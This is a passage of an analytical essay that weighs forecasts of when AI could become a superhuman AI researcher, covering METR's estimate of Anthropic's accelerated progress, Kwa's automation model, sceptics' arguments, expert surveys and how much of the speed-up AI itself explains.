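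The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. He argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, a model of Greenblatt's implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. Tadepalli is inferring what Anthropic would sensibly have done, and confirming this would require internal figures.

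Tadepalli also doubts the very high uplift that Anthropic staff report. He prefers a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. He converts those answers to an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Combined with the 1.24 from experiments, that speedup gives a pace of about 1.4, which matches Ord's reading but is well below the 1.9 needed to explain METR's result. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant, and the survey leaves out whatever help it gave. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher than the survey implies.

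His other evidence is that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have caught up with competitors on public benchmarks. If internal AI mattered as much as METR's report suggests, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

Even if all these critics are right about the pace, that alone doesn't produce a three-year forecast. The AI Futures Project's straight-line extrapolation of research taste would still reach a SAR by about January 2028 at 1.4 times the old pace, and by about July 2028 at the old pace. To forecast 2029, someone also has to think that AI has further to go before a SAR than the AI Futures Project estimates, or that progress will be slower over the last part.

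### A model in which the last tasks take longest

Thomas Kwa of METR, whose uplift estimate appeared earlier, built a simple model of that slower last part. METR published it in February 2026 as *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, so his has eight parameters instead of 33. He also disliked how much the AI Futures Model's forecasts depended on the shape of the time-horizon curve, since changing one setting could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

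Kwa's model tracks *f*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. With zero substitution between tasks, if AI can do half the work, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. If AI can do 90%, they get ten times as much done. In general, AI multiplies human labour by 1 / (1 − *f*).

This labour and the company's computing power together improve software efficiency, *S*, which is how much the company gets out of each chip. The yearly growth rate of *S* is proportional to:

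(*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(−β)

Here *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (*C* × *S*) grows.

| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
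| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | between 4.5 and 67 times |
| Labour's share of the two exponents, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Sum of the two exponents, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3–1 |
| Human researchers | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Computing power | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then 2 times a year, falling to 1.25 times by 2058 |

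Kwa calls these basically educated guesses, and he spent about 15 hours on the project. He couldn't test the model on earlier years because AI automated so little research before 2025.

The S-shaped curve makes the final stage of automation slow. In the middle of Kwa's range, a roughly 17-fold increase in effective compute takes automation from 50% to 73%, and three more such increases take it to 88%, 95% and then 98%. With every input at the middle of its range, the equations give 90% automation in spring 2029 but 99% only in early 2033. Kwa's median date for 99% across many simulations is similar, in mid- to late 2032.

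That is beyond the three-year path if 99% automation is the right equivalent of a SAR. The model can't show whether it is, because it has no separate measure of research taste and never reaches 100% automation. A company whose AI does 90% of research tasks might still need people, for the reason given at the start of this section.

Kwa made three assumptions that he describes as deliberately conservative, and the evidence since February bears on each differently.

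- *Capability growth doesn't bend upward by itself.* METR's later report strains this assumption most. In the middle-of-range run, software progress slows from 5 times a year to a little over 4 times by late 2027, because harder problems slightly outweigh AI's help. Anthropic's measured progress instead sped up.
- *AI never automates everything.* Nothing has contradicted this yet, since METR found people still in control of research at Anthropic.
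- *AI's strength at one task can't make up for weakness at another.* The evidence is unclear. In this model, the uplift of 12 that Anthropic staff report would mean that AI already does 92% of research tasks, a level the middle-of-range run reaches in 2029. If the staff are overestimating, as Tadepalli thinks, there is no such lead.

Kwa also assumed that computing power can make up for a lack of researchers more easily than it can in the AI Futures Model, which shortens his timelines.

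### What would bring the model to 2029

A few changes to the middle-of-range run move the date by years.

| Change, with other inputs at the middle of their ranges | Date |
|---|---|
| No change | 99% in early 2033 |
| Ask for 90% automation instead of 99% | 90% in spring 2029 |
| Automation goes from 50% to 73% when effective compute grows 6 times, instead of 17 | 99% in autumn 2029 |
| Improvements get harder to find as slowly as Kwa's range allows (β = 0.3) | 99% in early 2030 |
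| Effective compute grows at 1.4 times its initial pace throughout | 99% around the start of 2030 |
| Effective compute grows at 1.9 times its initial pace throughout | 99% around the end of 2028 |

The last two rows use a constant pace instead of the model's feedback. This assumes that Kwa's starting figures, which amount to 13-fold growth in effective compute each year, describe the pace before Anthropic's acceleration, and that each point on Anthropic's index corresponds to the same multiplication of effective compute. On those assumptions, using Ord's 1.4 rather than METR's 1.9 changes the result by about a year. The required growth in effective compute matters just as much, and nobody has measured it well. Kwa suggested measuring it by repeating uplift studies over time, or by having older models attempt the work that people now give to newer ones.

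Most of Kwa's simulations produced 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, even without full automation or superhuman taste. He thinks any reasonable model will predict a SAR before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

### The objection that it ignores compounding

Forecasters who predict one year think steady extrapolation misses the main effect, AI's growing contribution to research. Lifland and colleagues estimate mid-2028 based on the uplift staff members report, but they say this estimate leaves out that growing contribution and that even assuming exponential growth may be too conservative.

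Kwa's model includes compounding, but the effect is small because labour gets little weight. With the exponents in the middle of their ranges, making researchers 21 times as productive makes software progress only 1.9 times as fast, before allowing for problems getting harder.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives labour more weight and works backward from METR's result. If training compute hasn't sped up, better software must account for the whole acceleration, so doubling overall progress requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the software figure, or about 4 to 9 times after allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimate. The easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, which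 raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times, close to the 12 times reported by Anthropic staff.

The same calculation raises a problem for Kwa's inputs. The AI Futures Project attributes enough of the acceleration to AI to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which would require software to improve about 2.1 times as fast. That takes an uplift of about 35 if labour's exponent is in the middle of Kwa's range, far more than even Anthropic staff claim, and about 8.5 if it is at the top. So either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, which makes compounding stronger, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes. Someone who forecasts three years using a model like Kwa's more or less has to accept the second explanation.

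### The objection that it still assumes too much

Sceptics think the three-year path trusts benchmarks too much. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, AI won't automate months-long projects by mid-2028. Epoch AI also found that the acceleration in its measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It is much harder to check whether a research direction is a good one.

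Kwa's S-shaped curve assumes that every remaining task will eventually be automated as effective compute grows. He chose it because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 100%, without observations of how the last tenth of research becomes automated. He found that slow automation alone pushes the date to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than 37 times as much effective compute. But some skills might not improve much with effective compute at all, and no value for that increase in compute can represent this.

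The three-year path also depends on heavy investment. In Kwa's model, companies double their research staff and more than double their computing power every year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly. If AI reaches 90% automation in 2029 but can't yet replace the people who do the rest, companies will face the hardest part of the work just as growth in staff and computing power slows.

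## The case that both paths are too short

Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports both figures from a conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts that chance above 50%. The conversation came out on 27 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, so Erdil still held the longer view after that report.

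The better-known arguments for the longer view are older than METR's report and address different questions. Ramez Naam expects AI to do its own research eventually, but he doesn't expect runaway self-improvement. Andrej Karpathy has doubted that agents will become reliable soon, and Yann LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could arrive in 2027 without contradicting Naam's main argument, or Narayanan and Kapoor's.

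### A feedback loop that runs down

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam, the futurist whose comparison of benchmarks with OpenAI's internal data appeared earlier, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

In the simplest version of such a loop, each gain leads to a proportional gain in the next round. Suppose a new model makes AI software 10% more efficient. If each 10% gain leads to another, the loop sustains itself. If the loop is five times too weak for that, the next gain is 2%, the one after is 0.4%, and the total, including the first 10%, is about 12.5%. If it is ten times too weak, the total is about 11%. In either case, nearly all progress still has to come from outside the loop, through more chips, money and data.

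Naam expects AI progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of other technologies, and he expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point. But he doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. His figure is therefore more relevant to what happens after a SAR than to when one arrives. It affects a forecast's arrival date only if the forecast relies on AI speeding up its own development, and the AI Futures Project's straight-line extrapolation of research taste doesn't.

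He calls the calibration behind the figure tentative. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This comparison probably understates how much the tokens helped, because experiments also need chips, and a researcher with more help may choose better experiments instead of running more of them.

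A company could try to make up for weak returns by running millions of AI researchers at once. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* uses experiments on teams of agents to address this, and finds that adding agents gets through many problems faster but helps much less with solving harder ones. In the clearest evidence on larger teams, each time the number of agents is multiplied by the same factor, the gain is the same as the last one or smaller. If going from 10 agents to 100 adds 5 points to a score, going from 100 to 1,000 adds at most another 5.

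Models that predict an explosion assume that adding research labour speeds up progress much more. Naam points out that in Chan and colleagues' model, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. At that rate, ten times the labour makes progress about 24 times as fast, compared with about 3 times if output grew only with the square root of labour.

The experiments may not settle which assumption is right for AI research, because a score on one hard problem measures something different from the output of a research department. Naam also says he has less experimental data than he would like. He says independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of workers. A company testing a thousand small changes to a training method has a thousand fairly independent jobs, if it has the chips to run them. Working out why a large training run failed is harder to divide up.

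One of Naam's arguments in September was that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating, according to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 summary of the debate. METR's report has since made that claim outdated, and even most of the report's critics accept that Anthropic sped up.

The acceleration alone doesn't refute the 5–10 figure, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research for a while as AI takes over more tasks from people. The evidence against Naam would be stronger if the pace kept rising after AI had automated most of the work, without a matching rise in chips and spending.

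Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which supports Naam on separate grounds. But this is again an argument about an explosion, with no date for a SAR.

### Whether agents, or language models, are good enough

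Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) was about a decade away. He thought agents lacked several abilities that human employees have, such as continuing to learn on the job. He believed these problems could be solved, but not quickly.

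His experience with cars made him wary of impressive demonstrations. A system that works 90% of the time makes a good demonstration, but going from 90% to 99% can take about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. These later gains matter a great deal in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its tasks. At 99.9%, it finishes 90%.

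This argument is less convincing for research than for driving, because an agent can repeat a failed experiment, while a crash can't be undone. It still applies to mistakes that nobody notices, such as a test that measured the wrong thing.

Karpathy's more recent comments sound quite different. In an October 2026 post, reported in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he described advanced AI completing in weeks what might have taken some of the industry's most experienced people years. He thought most professionals still saw only a modest uplift, while a few were experiencing "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". The post doesn't give a new date for AGI, so it's unclear whether he has kept his estimate of a decade. But it makes the 2025 interview a weak source for his current views on agents.

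LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more basic objection. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. He thinks human-level intelligence needs a model of how the world works, learned largely from video and other sensory data, so that a system can predict the results of its actions and plan. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still didn't consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence.

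He has also made arguments that can be checked, including that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate, the probability is less than 1% after 500 tokens. Models now write many thousands of tokens to complete programming tasks that take people hours, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. It is probably the assumption that models can't recover, since they can run their code, see that it fails and fix it.

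In 2022, LeCun also said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, no matter how large the model was. Within a couple of years, language models were answering such questions correctly.

These failures don't show that LeCun is wrong about human-level intelligence in general, which includes acting in the physical world. But a SAR works almost entirely on computers. Even if he is right that a language model will never understand a kitchen as well as a child does, a company might still prefer language models to its human researchers. His view implies a late SAR only if AI research itself depends on whatever the models are missing.

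### Why a useful technology may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, 19 months before METR's report. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and the time people and organisations take to adopt those products and change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to be redesigned around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons. Hospitals, banks and courts also have good reason to move slowly with a system whose mistakes are harmful.

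An AI company doing its own research avoids most of these delays. It has no outside customer to persuade, its staff build the tools they use, and a failed experiment rarely hurts anybody. So slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence about when a SAR will arrive. It is much better evidence about how soon AI will do most office work in practice, especially since much of the gain in code written is already lost before products are released.

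Tom Reed's *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (May 2026) extends the argument from adoption to ability. Reed thinks that nobody can become good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that this supply comes only from slow, laborious contact with the real world. If he is right, an AI that never left the data centre would become very good at AI research without becoming good at everything. This would not affect the one-year path to a SAR, since a company has plenty of AI research problems in-house, but it would lengthen the step from a SAR to TED-AI, the milestone at which AI could automate white-collar work in general.

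### What the surveys asked

Surveys are the usual evidence that most experts expect a longer wait. The most detailed recent one is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

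The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

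People who quote 2050 often leave out the condition. Multiplying the two median answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the two medians may come from different people.)

The question also asks what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. The blogger titotal criticised an earlier survey question for a similar reason. That question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, and readers could easily mistake the answers for probabilities of the progress itself. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the wording of *Introducing LEAP* in response.

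The panel is quoted alongside AI Impacts, which surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, and Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
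| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Metaculus forecasters, as of July 2026 | One system passes a long conversation test, exams and programming problems, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, but they were 69 years apart. On Metaculus, a weaker version of the general AI question, without the model car requirement, had a median of August 2028.

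None of these dates is a forecast of when a SAR will arrive. The Institute's definition covers every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the hardest one to automate, while a SAR has to be good only at AI research. A SAR that a company kept for its own use wouldn't count as commercially available, and one that cost twenty times as much as a human researcher would exceed the cost limit. The one-year and three-year forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while respondents to these surveys could allow for a deliberate slowdown.

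A panelist could consistently expect a SAR in 2028 and AGI in 2050, but the combination would be unusual. AI would have to take over AI research and then fail for more than 20 years to learn some other desk job. That is roughly the world Reed describes and the opposite of what Kokotajlo expects. The surveys don't measure when a SAR will arrive, but they are evidence against what the one-year forecasters expect to happen after it.

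### What 25 researchers said about an explosion

Interviews address the question more directly. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in the industry.

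Only two of the 25 people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Elsewhere, Field and colleagues say that all but one acknowledged the possibility of autonomous improvement. Sixteen nevertheless cited technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth, so most of the doubters thought self-improvement was possible but questioned how far or how fast it would go. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data.

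Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones. If that is right, AI could produce many plausible proposals without getting much closer to a SAR.

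Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. To explain the disagreement, people in the companies said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and sceptics said that companies have to impress investors.

We can't infer from these numbers what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had already published on the subject or came through personal contacts, so people who take the idea seriously are probably overrepresented. Field and colleagues also didn't ask for probabilities by date, and all the interviews took place more than a year before METR's report.

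### Benchmarks are not jobs

The people who give late dates have also underestimated near-term progress. In spring 2026, the Institute's experts predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for a horizon of eight hours. That is hard to reconcile with their forecast for 2026, which implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that pace, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027 even from the starting point of 1.5 hours, and in early 2027 from the Mythos result.

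AI has also advanced faster in mathematics than experts expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. A panel that expected progress this fast would have given a higher number, though the early result doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong. The Institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

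Some people have changed their minds for reasons like these. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have guessed superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and thinks AIs will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

Sceptics answer that benchmark tasks differ from real jobs. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, and it doesn't require knowing what a colleague decided last month. Patel accepts much of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and that this limits their productivity at work. He thinks it is totally wrong to look at GPT-6 and assume it can automate all white-collar work.

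He makes an exception for AI research, because he thinks it resembles the domains where AI has improved fastest. Smith quotes him arguing that AI went from worse than most people to better than the best wherever it could check answers and practise thousands of times. An agent can try thousands of changes to a training method, for example, and check whether each one lowers a small model's error. But it might take months and a large training run to discover that a research direction was a bad choice, so the interviewees' distinction between ideas and execution matters a lot here. OpenAI's slow progress on its own real research tasks also gives the sceptics some support.

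Naam's observation that no company had shown AI doing its research autonomously also still holds. In September he noted that Anthropic's chart showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none entirely on its own, and METR still found people in control in the autumn. This is evidence that a SAR hasn't arrived, but weaker evidence about how far away one is, because the share of tasks completed without people could stay near zero until AI can do the last part of each task, then rise quickly.

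Parts of Erdil's forecast can be tested before 2040. He expects that by next year AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Neither achievement would show that a SAR is close, but beating an unfamiliar game requires learning it while playing, and Karpathy and Patel both thought learning on the job was among the abilities AIs lacked.

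## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Much of the recent change in forecasts comes from METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR published the estimate on 5 November 2026, along with a guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Several outsiders have re-analysed some of the benchmark scores behind the pace estimate. The guess about AI's share is harder to assess, because it depends much more on METR's judgement and on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report.

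### What METR saw at Anthropic

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records. According to METR's list, quoted by Zvi, these records included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many areas of work, headcount, staff surveys, merged code and spending on AI agents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records of how good they were.

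Anthropic could decline requests, and declined a few that it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. The check might also have helped answer the question of pace, because a company that moves chips from safety research to capabilities research can improve its models faster without any help from AI.

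METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when a conclusion depended on the removed evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought revealing exactly what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a decent reason if the hidden evidence describes effective research methods. But the redactions also keep readers from judging how strong that evidence is,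 and McCandlish himself finds it "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the work.

METR has some ties to Anthropic, though none that would obviously produce a factor of two. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic had its own interest in the result, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It's hard to say which result would have suited it, because rapid AI-driven progress could attract investors but also alarm regulators.

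### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models gained points on the AECI, the company's capabilities index, before and after October 2025. It could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day when most employees got access. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user's re-analysis of METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025.

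METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic had previously reported in the system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks) for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR added newer models. The Indian Express lists three recent unreleased ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. These models come at the end of the trend line, where a few extra scores can change its slope considerably.

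METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. It covers possible errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the way the index converts test results into points. For example, suppose three successive models solve 50%, 73% and 88% of a set of tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly in difficulty, the second gain in ability is about two-thirds as large as the first. If most tasks are moderately difficult and very hard ones are rare, the two gains can be equal.

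METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about difficulty, and it thinks most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. Anthropic's models also score close to full marks on more and more of the benchmarks, which probably makes the problem worse, because a model that solves nearly everything can show further progress only on the few hardest tasks.

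The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the company has accelerated by less than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Ord and Tadepalli also arrived at 1.4, but by different arguments, and the match may be a coincidence.

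METR's overall judgement of about 2 draws on the interviews and the hidden records as well as the index figure of 1.9. Distrusting the index is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the judgement, though readers can't check the other evidence behind it. Some of the team disagreed with the judgement, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

### One jump or a steeper line

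Two years of progress in one year can happen in more than one way, and the difference affects how much progress to expect in 2027. Suppose the index rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and 30 points in the year after. Anthropic may have moved to a steady pace of 30 points a year, in which case the coming year would add another 30. Alternatively, one unusually large training run may have added 6 points at once while everything else improved at 24 points a year, in which case the coming year would add 24.

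dprkay redrew METR's graph to test this, treating the arrival of Anthropic's larger Mythos model as a jump. A jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits the scores quite well. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, which gives researchers time to benefit from it, the figure is 1.69. METR has a good argument against a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but this combination survives it.

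dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic improved its models at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The trend would then be bending upward, as one-year forecasters expect. But the graph contains few models, the error bars are very big, and dprkay allows that the pattern may be noise.

Fitted separately, Anthropic's smaller Opus models have recently gained almost 35 points a year. That is faster than the larger Mythos models, which they would soon overtake if this pace continued. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic can now train Opus models on Mythos's output. The gain from catching up this way happens only once, so it would be a mistake to extend their recent pace into 2027.

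### How METR arrived at AI's share

METR began with reasons to think a large acceleration was unlikely. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which includes a German translation of METR's summary, says that improvements bring diminishing returns and that progress depends on growing computing power. To speed up markedly despite these limits, Anthropic would probably need a large increase in some other input.

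METR had Anthropic's figures for training in many areas and is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up. Faster growth would have been the simplest explanation for the change. Growth at the old rate can't explain it, because that growth was already contributing before October 2025. METR's finding doesn't rule out a single large training run that raised scores all at once or, as Tadepalli objected, more chips for experiments.

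The remaining possible causes are AI labour, human labour and new methods, and the interviews contain support for each. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay counted two mentions of hiring among the eleven researchers that METR quotes, and found a third researcher who favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic had redacted.

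METR had no decisive evidence on the question, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's 80% figure for October 2026 is a subjective estimate. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

This account of the timing doesn't fit easily with a straight line. If Anthropic was already at 1.9 times the old pace in late 2025, largely for other reasons, and is still at 1.9 with AI causing 80% of the increase, then the other causes must have shrunk just as AI's contribution grew. That could happen if a new training method had produced a burst of easy gains. Otherwise, the pace must have risen during 2026, as in dprkay's version, and a single line doesn't show the rise.

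The size of AI's effect depends on both uncertain numbers. METR says AI probably caused more than half of the acceleration, so the middle column below roughly matches the low end of that view.

| Overall pace compared with the old rate | Pace from AI alone, if it caused half of the acceleration | Pace from AI alone, if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

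An AI effect of 1.2 would be useful to Anthropic but would not by itself suggest that a superhuman AI researcher is close. An effect of 2.4 would already be more than the AI Futures Project assumed when it moved its forecast to 2027.

### What Anthropic had reported before November

Anthropic's reports from earlier in 2026 suggest a similar pace, but they have been an unreliable guide to what the company believed. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. The staff survey Anthropic cited had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and the company had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

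In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR read a private version that expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, since someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.3.

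The wording matters because Anthropic has committed to treating certain levels of acceleration as warnings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further in November. Based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as though the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

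Between these reports, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Opus 5.5, which came out about six weeks before METR published. McCandlish has promised a further analysis from the company, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic also tracks AI's role in its research with an automation index. Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research by this measure, up from under 1% six months earlier. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from this data that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

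This index is hard to convert into a speedup. If AI did 26% of the work with no human effort and people did the rest at their old speed, they would get about 1.35 times as much done. The actual saving from that 26% is smaller because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, but AI also helps with much of the rest. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, which adds another source of error.

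### Why twelve times as productive is not twelve times as fast

Anthropic employees said in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimate was about half that a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

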